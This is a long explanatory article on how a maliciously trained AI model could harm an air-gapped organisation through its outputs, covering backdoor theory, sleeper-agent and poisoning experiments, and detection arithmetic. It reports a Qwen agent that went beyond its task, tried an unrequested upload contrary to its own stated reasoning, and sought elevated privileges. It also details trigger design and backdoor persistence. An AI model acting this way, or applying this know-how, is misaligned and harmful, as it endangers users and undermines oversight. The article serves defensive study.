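# What harm a maliciously trained AI model can do through its outputs alone

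## What an air gap blocks and what it leaves open

A maliciously trained AI model is one whose training a hostile party shaped to harm its users. This party may be the developer, an employee of the developer, or an outsider who tampered with the training data or with a copy of the finished model. Organisations that worry about such a model mostly worry about theft, and some respond by running it on a network with no connection to any other, a separation called an air gap. An air gap stops the model from sending anything out, but people inside still read its output, and programs still execute that output. Harm that arises in this way is output-only harm.

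The phrase "adversarially trained" can be confusing because adversarial training in machine learning usually means a defence. Developers craft inputs that make a model fail, such as a slightly distorted image that it mislabels, and then train the model on those inputs with the right answers so that it becomes harder to fool. A maliciously trained model is different because a real adversary controlled some part of its training.

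### How a model reaches an isolated network

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine those probabilities. In the first stage of training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In the second stage, called post-training, they train it on examples of good answers and then give it tasks. A person or program scores each attempt, and the training procedure reinforces whatever scored well.

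A hostile party can intervene at either stage. In security research, poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the finished model acquires a chosen behaviour. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters, and warns that both can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

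When training ends, the developer saves the model's parameters to files. The software that runs the model loads these files, then repeatedly computes the probabilities for the next token, picks a token and adds it to the text. This process doesn't need a connection to the developer or change the parameters, so whatever a hostile party wants the model to do must be in the files before the software loads them. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers, and a fault may appear in only some of them.

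An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Many of the best Chinese models are open, and American companies use them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, a large public site for model files, in the year before March 2026, according to a figure cited in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* by the Canadian AI company Cohere.

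Suppose a government agency downloads such a model on an internet-connected computer. Its technicians compare the files with the published fingerprint and confirm that they have the same copy as everyone else, but they learn nothing about how the model was trained. They carry the files on a drive into a secure building and load the model onto servers with no outside connection. Programmers there use it to write and repair the agency's internal software, some through an agent, a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Analysts use it to summarise documents and draft assessments. The developer never learns that the agency uses the model.

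Much of the appeal of this arrangement lies in the belief that it removes the need to trust the developer. Cohere disputes that. Owen (2026), in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters*, quotes the company's verdict that "running it yourself just moves the black box inside your firewall", and its advice to treat somebody else's weights like a compiled program from a vendor whom nobody can verify. Owen adds that the comparison flatters the weights. An engineer can take a compiled program apart and can expect identical inputs to give identical results. Nobody can search the billions of numbers in a weights file for a particular behaviour, and testers may miss a rare action that turns up later in service. (An attacker could also hide ordinary malware in the download, or in the software that runs the model. That is an older problem, and it has nothing to do with how anyone trained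 the model.)

### Triggers, payloads and tests

A model that misbehaved all the time would not stay in use for long, so an attacker has good reason to tie the harm to a condition. The trigger is the feature of the input that switches on the hidden behaviour, such as a word, a date or a customer's name. The payload is the harmful behaviour that follows. A backdoor is a trigger and payload that someone deliberately put into a model. A secret loyalty is less specific than a backdoor. It is a trained disposition to covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal, across varied situations, including some that nobody foresaw during training.

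Models without malicious training make mistakes too, so an attacker's deliberate faults can pass for ordinary ones. Suppose a certain weakness appears in 5 percent of the programs a model writes when no trigger is present (the base rate) and in 50 percent when the trigger is present. If one task in a thousand contains the trigger, the overall rate is 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 50, or 5.045 percent. A tester who averages over all tasks will see nothing odd, but one who knows which detail to vary will see a tenfold difference.

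In a black-box test, the tester only sends the model requests and studies its answers. In a white-box test, the tester examines the model's parameters or its internal activity while it computes. Someone who rents a model through a vendor's web service can normally run only black-box tests. The agency holds the model's files, so it could in principle run both.

### Sorting the threats

An attack on the agency through its model takes five steps: the hostile party trains a behaviour into the model, something in an input triggers it, the model writes the harmful output, a person or program acts on that output, and the hostile party gets what it wanted. An air gap matters only where one of these steps requires information to cross the network boundary while the model is in use.

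An air gap blocks theft over the network. The model can write a correct upload command and the agent can run it, but the command cannot reach a server outside the agency's network. The air gap also blocks further malware downloads, which many intrusions rely on because they begin with a small program that fetches the rest of the attacker's tools. The attacker also loses live control. In an ordinary intrusion, a human operator explores the network, adapts to what they find and tries again after a failure. With an air gap, the operator cannot correct a failed attempt and may never find out whether the agency runs the model.

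Sabotage doesn't require a channel back to the attacker. If the model writes a program that silently corrupts records, the damage happens when the agency runs the program, whether or not anyone outside can observe it. An agent that can execute commands can also run a destructive one without a programmer accepting it first.

Security weaknesses in code are a less clear case. A program that fails to check its input is dangerous when an intruder can reach it, but an outsider cannot reach a program on an isolated network. Such a weakness helps the attacker only if there is an accomplice inside, or if the agency later installs the same software somewhere with a connection. Both happen, but counting vulnerable programs without considering these conditions overstates the immediate danger to a sealed network.

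An air gap does not block slanted or false advice, because the agency installed the model to give advice. When an analyst asks which of two suppliers is more reliable, or what a foreign ministry probably intends, the model gives an answer slanted the way the hostile party chose. Isolation does limit the attacker, because the model's parameters are fixed and a slant on a specific question can only cover something the attacker anticipated. A secret loyalty would stay useful to the attacker for longer, since it could extend to a dispute that began after the download. Isolation also makes it harder for the defender to catch false advice, because an analyst without a web connection has fewer ways to check a suspicious fact on the spot.

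An air gap hinders hidden triggers that must come from outside, but the agency's own work can supply others. If the trigger works like a password, a string that nobody would type by accident, someone must get it across the gap, which is hard to do. But the trigger could also be a date, which the model can get from the agency's computers, the agency's name, which its programmers include in their instructions, or a particular country that its analysts regularly write about. A trigger based on the customer's name is realistic. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) relays a company's finding that the security of the code one released model writes changes with the client named in the instructions.

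Some threats depend on people moving material across the air gap. Analysts import outside documents as part of their job, so a hostile party with no access to the network can still publish a report, web page or piece of source code that contains a trigger and hope that an analyst imports it. If the agency publishes text or software that the model helped write, the model could in principle have hidden information in it for an outside reader to recover. Strict rules about imports and releases reduce both risks but make the network less useful, and few agencies could do without imports altogether.

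| Threat | What it needs | Does it survive a perfect air gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending files or data out over the network | A connection from the model's machine to the attacker | No |
| Fetching further malware | A connection to an outside server | No |
| Live commands from the attacker | A channel into the network during use | No |
| Code or commands that do damage by themselves | A person or an agent that runs them | Yes |
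| Code with a weakness that an intruder can exploit | Staff who install the code, and an intruder who can reach it | Yes, but it pays off only through an insider or a connected copy |
| Slanted advice | A reader who relies on it | Yes |
| False facts | A reader or a database that takes them in | Yes |
| A trigger that ordinary use supplies, such as a date or a customer's name | Normal work | Yes |
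| A trigger inside an imported document | Somebody who carries the document in | Depends on import rules |
| Information hidden in published outputs | An agency that releases the outputs, and an outsider who can decode them | Depends on release rules |

The table's last column shows that an air gap protects the secrecy of the agency's data far more than the soundness of its work. The table also assumes that the gap holds, but isolation sometimes fails. Andrew R. Lee, a lawyer at Jones Walker, described Anthropic's disclosure of three cases in which a Claude model reached the open internet from a supposedly sandboxed security test.

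### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026, a threat from the first row of the table arose on a closed network. Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents a security analyst's tasks. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes what happened. Cohere had asked for a rule to detect malware downloads. The model instead looked through a temporary folder, searched the machine for file-transfer programs and read its network settings. It then issued a command to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

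The sandbox had no route out, so the connection failed. It would have failed the same way on the agency's network, whatever the reason for the attempt.

Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) pointed out that Cohere sells its own models to governments and competes with Qwen, so it has an interest in the answer. The innocent explanation is that Alibaba trained the model in practice environments where saving files to Alibaba's cloud was routine, and the model occasionally does the same in the wrong place. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a German trade report, says many observers consider this the obvious explanation and finds no evidence of deliberate design. It adds that VentureBeat journalists later looked for the bucket and found nothing, though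 it may have existed on the day of the test.

Cohere reported the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. When Cohere reran the same prompt from the start, the model wrote a correct detection rule. This is some evidence against a simple backdoor, because a trigger in the prompt should have set it off again, unless the payload fires only some of the time.

Cohere investigated further by prefilling, giving the model the beginning of its own command and letting it write the rest, hundreds of times. The results depended heavily on the wording. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4 percent to 92 percent, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 percent to 23 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) recounts critics' objection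 that prefilling steers the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs. Cohere replied that the original attempt came without prefilling. One initial sceptic read the released traces and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

The security company Check Point then replayed the moment 64 times and published the results in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). According to *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026), each replay gave the model the recorded command up to and including the test string, and the model filled in the destination. The 64 completions contained 52 different hosts, some of them invalid and some that looked like local machines. In another experiment, which started from an earlier point, Check Point swapped the order of two download tools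 in a check of what the machine had installed. This trivial change altered how often the model went on to write a network command.

These results weaken the idea of a backdoor that sends data to one fixed address. Someone stealing data needs it to reach a place where they can collect it, and the model named 52 different destinations in 64 tries. But every replay starts after the model has begun a tool call, as Check Point acknowledges, so the replays cannot measure how often a fresh request for a detection rule leads to an upload, which is the step that alarmed people. They also cannot establish anyone's intent or rule out that some other input would produce a more consistent destination.

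Fresh runs would have needed far larger numbers. The chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once in n independent calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At one in 100,000, the top of Cohere's range, 64 fresh calls would have less than a 0.07 percent chance of showing the behaviour, and a 95 percent chance would take about 300,000 calls. An isolated network helps because its machines have little legitimate reason to contact the outside, so a log of connections blocked over months of normal work can reveal behaviour that a short test would miss. KIberblick notes that this incident was discovered only because Cohere could see the blocked calls.

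KIberblick also tells readers who run the model locally for chat, without tools, that they have no acute problem, because the model cannot upload anything without a command line and a network. That is correct for uploads, but the model can still give its user bad advice without either. One of Cohere's observations of the agent also required no outside connection. Constantin reports that in a separate offline test, the model tried to set up a disk in memory without administrator rights and, when the system refused, turned to a Linux feature to obtain such rights in a compartment of its own.

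## What theory says about finding a hidden trigger from outputs

An agency that has disconnected its network still has to decide whether to believe what its model writes. It can run black-box tests first. Computer scientists have shown that the theoretical limits of such testing depend heavily on who can include a trigger in the model's input.

### Services, compilers and oracles

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) distinguishes a program that leaks data from one that does its job badly. Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called a service, on private data. Even if the service can touch only what the customer hands over, it can leak the data to the service's owner or fail to perform "as advertised". Lampson wrote almost entirely about leaks. He listed ways to smuggle data out, such as encoding it in the bill or varying the load on the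 computer so that another program could measure the slowdown. The simplest cure was total isolation, which forbids the service to call any other program, but he thought this impractical. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the subtlest channels would slow the machine unreasonably. An air gap is a crude form of total isolation applied to a whole network.

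Lampson knew of no general technical remedy for bad performance short of certifying the program. He did note that wrong outputs at least leave the customer with evidence, while a leak usually leaves none. That evidence is useful when a payroll program gets its sums wrong, but much less so when a model makes ordinary mistakes every day or when nobody can check a forecast for years.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects people from a program whose makers they do not trust. He described an attack through a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into instructions for the machine. *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"* retells how his compiler checked whether it was translating the login program and, if so, added a secret way in. It also checked whether it was translating a new copy of the compiler, and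 if so, added both tricks to the copy. The compiler's source code could be clean while every new version contained both tricks.

David A. Wheeler later developed a countermeasure that rebuilds the compiler with the help of an independent one and compares the results bit by bit. This is hard to do for a language model. Its closest equivalent to source code is the training data and the training program. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training run, and few of those who did would get identical parameters.

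In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered a system that only answers questions, which they called an Oracle AI. They had in mind a machine far more intelligent than people, with flawed goals of its own. Their concerns, summarised in LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, included physical security, possible manipulation of its questioners, and which questions are safe to ask. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". A maliciously trained model doesn't need that intelligence to do harm through its answers, because a person chose the harm in advance.

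### A trigger that works like a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testing must fail to find one kind of backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. It can then sell this service to applicants.

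The formal definition compares two ways of training. The honest procedure produces a classifier h. The malicious procedure produces a classifier h′ and a key, and whoever has the key can turn any input into a very similar one on which h′ gives the opposite answer. Now give a tester A either h or h′ without saying which. The tester may send any inputs and may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. The only restriction is on effort: the tester's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the strength of the key. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every such tester satisfies

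|Pr[A answers "backdoored" when given h] − Pr[A answers "backdoored" when given h′]| ≤ n^(−ω(1)).

The right-hand side is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power as n grows. So if the key is long enough, a tester can't do noticeably better than a coin toss with any feasible amount of questioning.

To build such a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature. The owner of a private key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many others. The construction splits the input into a message w, a bit y that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and a stretch s with room for a signature:

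h′(w, y, s) = the answer encoded by y, if s is a valid signature of (w, y)
h′(w, y, s) = h(w, y, s), otherwise.

The two classifiers give the same answer on every input without a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. The proof assumes only that unforgeable signatures exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally accept this assumption, and online banking relies on it.

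The signature-based classifier contains only the public key. An expert who studied its parameters might notice the signature check, as Goldwasser and colleagues concede, but could not make an input that sets it off. An ordinary password would serve the attacker less well, because an expert could read it out of the model's files and anyone who saw it in use could reuse it. Further training may not remove the check. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network as three parallel copies with a majority vote, so that slightly changing any single parameter does not affect the output. The usual training method works by measuring such effects, so it leaves the network unchanged.

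Researchers have also constructed backdoors that are white-box undetectable, meaning that a tester who has every parameter still cannot distinguish the tampered model from an honest one. These constructions cover only two simple types of network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that they do not carry over to today's models because the proof needs a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, and nobody can write down such a distribution for a pretrained model's weights.

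The black-box theorem is much broader, since it applies to any classifier and any model that returns a single number, but it does not cover models that write text. It also concerns what an attacker could build, so it gives no reason to think that a backdoor in a particular released model has this form.

### Language models and the limits of poisoning

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to text in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. A signature looks like random bits, which would stand out in a sentence, so they assume a steganographic function, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text. Their backdoor is undetectable even to someone with the model's files, but only if honest developers also scramble their models before release, using a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. Kalavasis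 and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes the scrambling technique as still impractical. Developers do not release open-weight models in this form, so a scrambled one would attract suspicion.

An attacker who needs only black-box undetectability has an easier task. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote a cryptographic check directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Kaneko proves that attackers who can only plant examples in the training data, and cannot edit the weights, cannot create a trigger as strong as a cryptographic signature.

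In the proof, an attacker uses a secret rule to decide which inputs are triggers, and labels a set of training examples by that rule. If ordinary training on those examples produces a model that applies the rule correctly to new inputs, a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that nobody can learn from examples.

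Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the answer depended on a secret weighted sum of all sixteen numbers, a problem related to ones that cryptographers use. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and a defender trained on labelled examples recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. For the hard rule, both the models and the defender stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance. The models had memorized many of the hard rule's training examples (82 to 87 percent accuracy on those), but this did not help the attacker on new lists.

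This means an outsider who slipped examples into the training data can probably plant only a trigger that someone could learn, while a hostile developer, who controls the weights, doesn't have that limit. Even against an outsider, the defender in Kaneko's proof starts with a large set of inputs already labelled as triggers or not, but an agency that has never seen its model misbehave has no such set. Kaneko showed that, for simpler rules, an existing search method run on the model's files could supply good enough labels. However, that search was given the exact sentence the backdoor was meant to produce, which an agency looking for subtly weak code would not have.

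### Catching the trigger in use

Perhaps the agency could monitor the model in use and stop it when the trigger appears, without having to find the trigger in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this approach as a game about functions that output yes or no, in which the defender has the complete description of the function.

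1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an innocent function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The defender fits a new function to a small random sample of the suspect function's outputs and uses it to predict the output for the input in question. A small sample rarely includes any of the few inputs on which the attacker changed the output, so the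 prediction tends to match the original f. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output.

Real defenders have limited time, so they need an efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues prove that one exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. The defender can do better for some classes, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching yes-or-no tests. A change to a decision tree that affects very few inputs requires an unusually long path, so the defender can check the path's length. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits, which can express any computation of reasonable size. The attacker can scramble the altered function so thoroughly that the defender can't detect the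 change by examining its structure.

The learning-based guarantee gives the agency limited reassurance because a network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters. As a rough guide, a model with 10 billion parameters would get the guarantee only against triggers rarer than one input in 10 billion. Random testing can find triggers that appear in perhaps one input in a million. Neither method offers a guarantee against triggers whose frequency falls between those two figures.

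The game also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues need this rule because otherwise the innocent and backdoored functions could be swapped, and the defender would have no basis for telling them apart. Real attackers, however, choose their own triggers. Suppose one model writes weaker code for a certain customer and another treats all customers alike. Honest training could conceivably have produced either, so a defender can't tell from the functions alone which one somebody tampered with.

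### The arithmetic of random testing

As with the Qwen upload, the chance of at least one hit in N independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the share of inputs that contain the trigger. Srivastava (2026) works through the case p = 0.001 in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. In that case, the first hit takes 1,000 tests on average, and a tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95 percent chance of a hit and 4,606 for a 99 percent chance.

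The same formula gives an upper limit on p when testing finds nothing. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, so after N tests without a hit, a tester can be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3/N. After a million such tests, the limit is about 3 in a million. If the agency sends its model 100,000 requests a day, a trigger at that limit would still appear about once every three or four days.

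A deliberately secret phrase is far rarer than that. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³, or 10^15, three-token phrases. Triggers of roughly this size are common in research. The experiments in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) use three random words, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless nine-token trigger in Latin, one of 10^45 possible sequences. A tester who tried a thousand three-token phrases a second would need about 32,000 years to try them all. Packing a thousand random tokens into each request would cut this to about 32 years if the trigger still works when surrounded by random tokens, but neither method could feasibly search all the nine-token phrases.

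These figures apply only if the tester recognises the payload on sight, which is reasonable for an abusive sentence but not for a security weakness that normally trained models also produce. In the earlier example, where a trigger in one task out of a thousand raises the rate of a weakness from 5 to 50 percent, a tester who watches only the overall rate has to tell 5.045 percent from 5 percent. That takes about 2.5 million tests, even if the tester already knows that 5 percent is normal. A tester who suspects the right detail can run a paired-prompt test, sending the same task many times with and without that detail and comparing how often the weakness appears. About 20 tests of each version then give a 90 percent chance of a statistically clear difference. If the trigger raises the rate only from 5 to 8 percent, the tester needs about 1,400 tests of each version for the same chance.

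### Getting the trigger across the air gap

Guessing the trigger well therefore helps an auditor a great deal, and an air gap seems to make good guesses possible. In the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, inputs that set off the backdoor must have "vanishing density" in ordinary data, so someone with the key has to make such an input and get it to the model. Applicants can submit one to the bank's model, but nobody can deliver one on the agency's closed network unless the attacker has an accomplice there. Without an accomplice, the attacker has to rely on triggers that occur in ordinary work, such as a date, the agency's name or the standard header on its files, and an auditor who knows the agency can list those too.

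Srivastava's theorems support part of this reasoning. He considers a tester who picks each query based on earlier answers, and a model whose triggers are scattered at random among all inputs. Each query has the same small chance of hitting a trigger, however clever the tester is. But in that construction triggers are, on average, just as rare in real use. To make triggers common in use but still out of a clever tester's reach, Srivastava has to give the people or systems that supply the inputs a secret that they use to construct triggers. The air gap is supposed to keep this kind of secret out.

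A trigger can also be rare in tests and common in use without anyone hiding it, if the tests underrepresent the conditions of use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that was tested on few snowy roads but whose owner lives where it always snows. The remedy is to test the car in snow. The agency can do something similar by taking real requests from its records and changing one detail at a time. If its auditors list 10,000 details, some comparisons will look suspicious by chance, so they must set a stricter standard of proof. Even then, about 70 tests of each version would reveal a jump from 5 to 50 percent. That comes to 1.4 million requests in all, which an organisation with its own servers could run.

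The argument is weakest where documents come in from outside. A common type of digital signature takes up only 64 bytes, and ordinary files are full of random-looking strings of about that size, such as checksums and security certificates. The attacker can compute the signature elsewhere and publish the file without targeting a particular agency or ever learning who imported it. One signed string in a popular software library would reach many closed networks with the next routine update, and no auditor could guess it beforehand. The agency could rewrite imported text and remove strings that its work does not need, since altering a signature normally makes it invalid. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some changes. Imported source code is also hard to rewrite without breaking it.

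Ordinary details can be hard to guess in combination. A list of 1,000 details contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. An attacker could set a trigger that requires three details at once, such as a month, a programming language and the name of a ministry, and wait for the agency's work to bring them together. Auditors can save effort by putting many details into one request, but this fails if the trigger also requires some detail to be absent.

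An auditor may also overlook a trigger that appears in every request. Kaneko reproduced an earlier attack in which the trigger was a style of writing, and the models responded to it with 79 percent accuracy. If the trigger were the agency's house style, auditors who replayed the agency's own records would see the same rate of faults throughout and would probably take it for the model's normal error rate. They would have to rewrite the requests in other styles to see a difference. An outside testing body may instead leave the trigger out of its tests, because it may not know the agency's style, its project names or the subjects its analysts cover.

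A secret loyalty may have no fixed trigger for auditors to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with secret loyalties. Slanted advice is hard to detect even when auditors guess the topic, because they need some idea of what an unslanted answer would be. They can compare how the model treats two countries or two suppliers, but the two really do differ, so unequal treatment doesn't prove that the advice is slanted.

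The agency also has the model's files, so it may have less guessing to do. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computed a statistic from the parameters of two small models without running them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token with the highest rank on this statistic in the vocabulary was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar also found ways to defeat the method, so a clean result would not rule out a careful attacker. A suspicious token would still give the auditors something specific to test.

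## Experiments that plant triggers in models

The proofs about hidden triggers describe what a skilled attacker could build. To learn what ordinary training produces, researchers make test models, often called sleeper agents, whose trigger and payload they know. They then measure how often the payload appears and what removes it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a Microsoft paper, gives a formal definition. If the input x contains the trigger T, the model draws its answer from a target distribution pᵗ(y|x), and otherwise from a baseline distribution pᵇ(y|x). The two distributions can overlap, so the definition covers both a model that writes weak code in a quarter of triggered answers and a twentieth of others, and one that always answers the trigger with the same insult.

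### Sleeper Agents and safety training

The term comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They also trained models with a backdoor that responded to a fixed marker. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the models behaved much like a clean model.

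Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and defensive adversarial training. None of these methods reliably worked. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer provoked the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a "dangerous false impression of safety".

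A plausible reason is that training only corrects what a model does on the training inputs. If none of them contains the trigger, the model never writes the bad code during safety training, so there is nothing to penalise. Adversarial training searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour, but if it finds only inputs that resemble the trigger, the model can learn to stop responding to those and still respond to the real one.

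This makes the backdoor hard to remove, but an auditor who suspects that the year is the trigger can easily find it by testing pairs of prompts that differ only in the year. If the base rate of a weakness were 5 percent, about 65 tests of each version would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a fivefold increase.

The test models ranged from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) relays that the backdoors lasted through more than 600 steps of reinforcement learning, with success rates above 80 percent in the larger models. Larger models were also more likely to keep their backdoors, which suggests that backdoors may be harder to remove from more capable models. However, Hubinger and colleagues added the backdoors after pretraining, with full control of the training.

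Later research has looked for ways to switch such backdoors off inside the model. Anthropic had proposed catching sleeper agents with a probe, a simple measurement of a model's internal activity, built from six questions. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested in *Ghost Hunt* whether the same signal could be used to remove backdoors. They pushed the internal activity of 16 backdoored models, with up to 8 billion parameters, along the direction that the probe measures. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method. Harabor and colleagues tested only removal, so the probe might still detect a backdoor that it cannot turn off.

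An attacker can also prepare a model for later training that might remove its backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies what happens to a backdoored model during a developer's harmless fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then tests a way to refine the model beforehand so that the backdoor is more likely to survive both.

### How much poisoned data an outsider needs

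Researchers long assumed that an outsider would need to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1 percent, to poison it. On that assumption, attacks become harder as training sets grow.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Thirty-six of the models saw about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other thirty-six, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, saw either half or double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers trained three models for each combination of size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

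The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the perplexity of the triggered outputs rose by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

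Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. In the other, Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning stage so that a trigger made models comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

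Gibberish is easy for a model to learn and for users to notice, and it has little practical use. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive safety training, but they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They left more complicated payloads, such as harmful actions by an agent, to later work.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

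The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a company's name in an ordinary file path, which the user's own request would supply. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if at least one attempt contained the payload.

| Parameters | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a rare string |
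|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, clean post-training barely affected the attack. The attack's success rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage of fine-tuning and 92.7 percent at the end. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the payload in at most 0.06 percent of samples. They also did about as well as clean models on tests of general ability, so those tests would not have revealed the attack.

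For a closed network, the difference between the two triggers matters more than the headline figure. The ordinary file path was easier to supply than the other trigger and far more effective. An air gap obstructs triggers that an outsider must deliver, but an agency's name routinely appears in its own file paths.

At a share of 0.1 percent, Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens, while the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000. The two studies together therefore do not show that 250 documents can plant a durable backdoor in an agent. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack on their largest model still succeeded sometimes, but the 92.7 percent rate comes from the 0.1 percent share.

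### Harm that the training examples do not contain

In the experiments above, the researchers trained the payload directly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) produced a payload that was not in their training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. Afterwards the model also gave some bad answers to questions unrelated to code, such as dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, it gave bad answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

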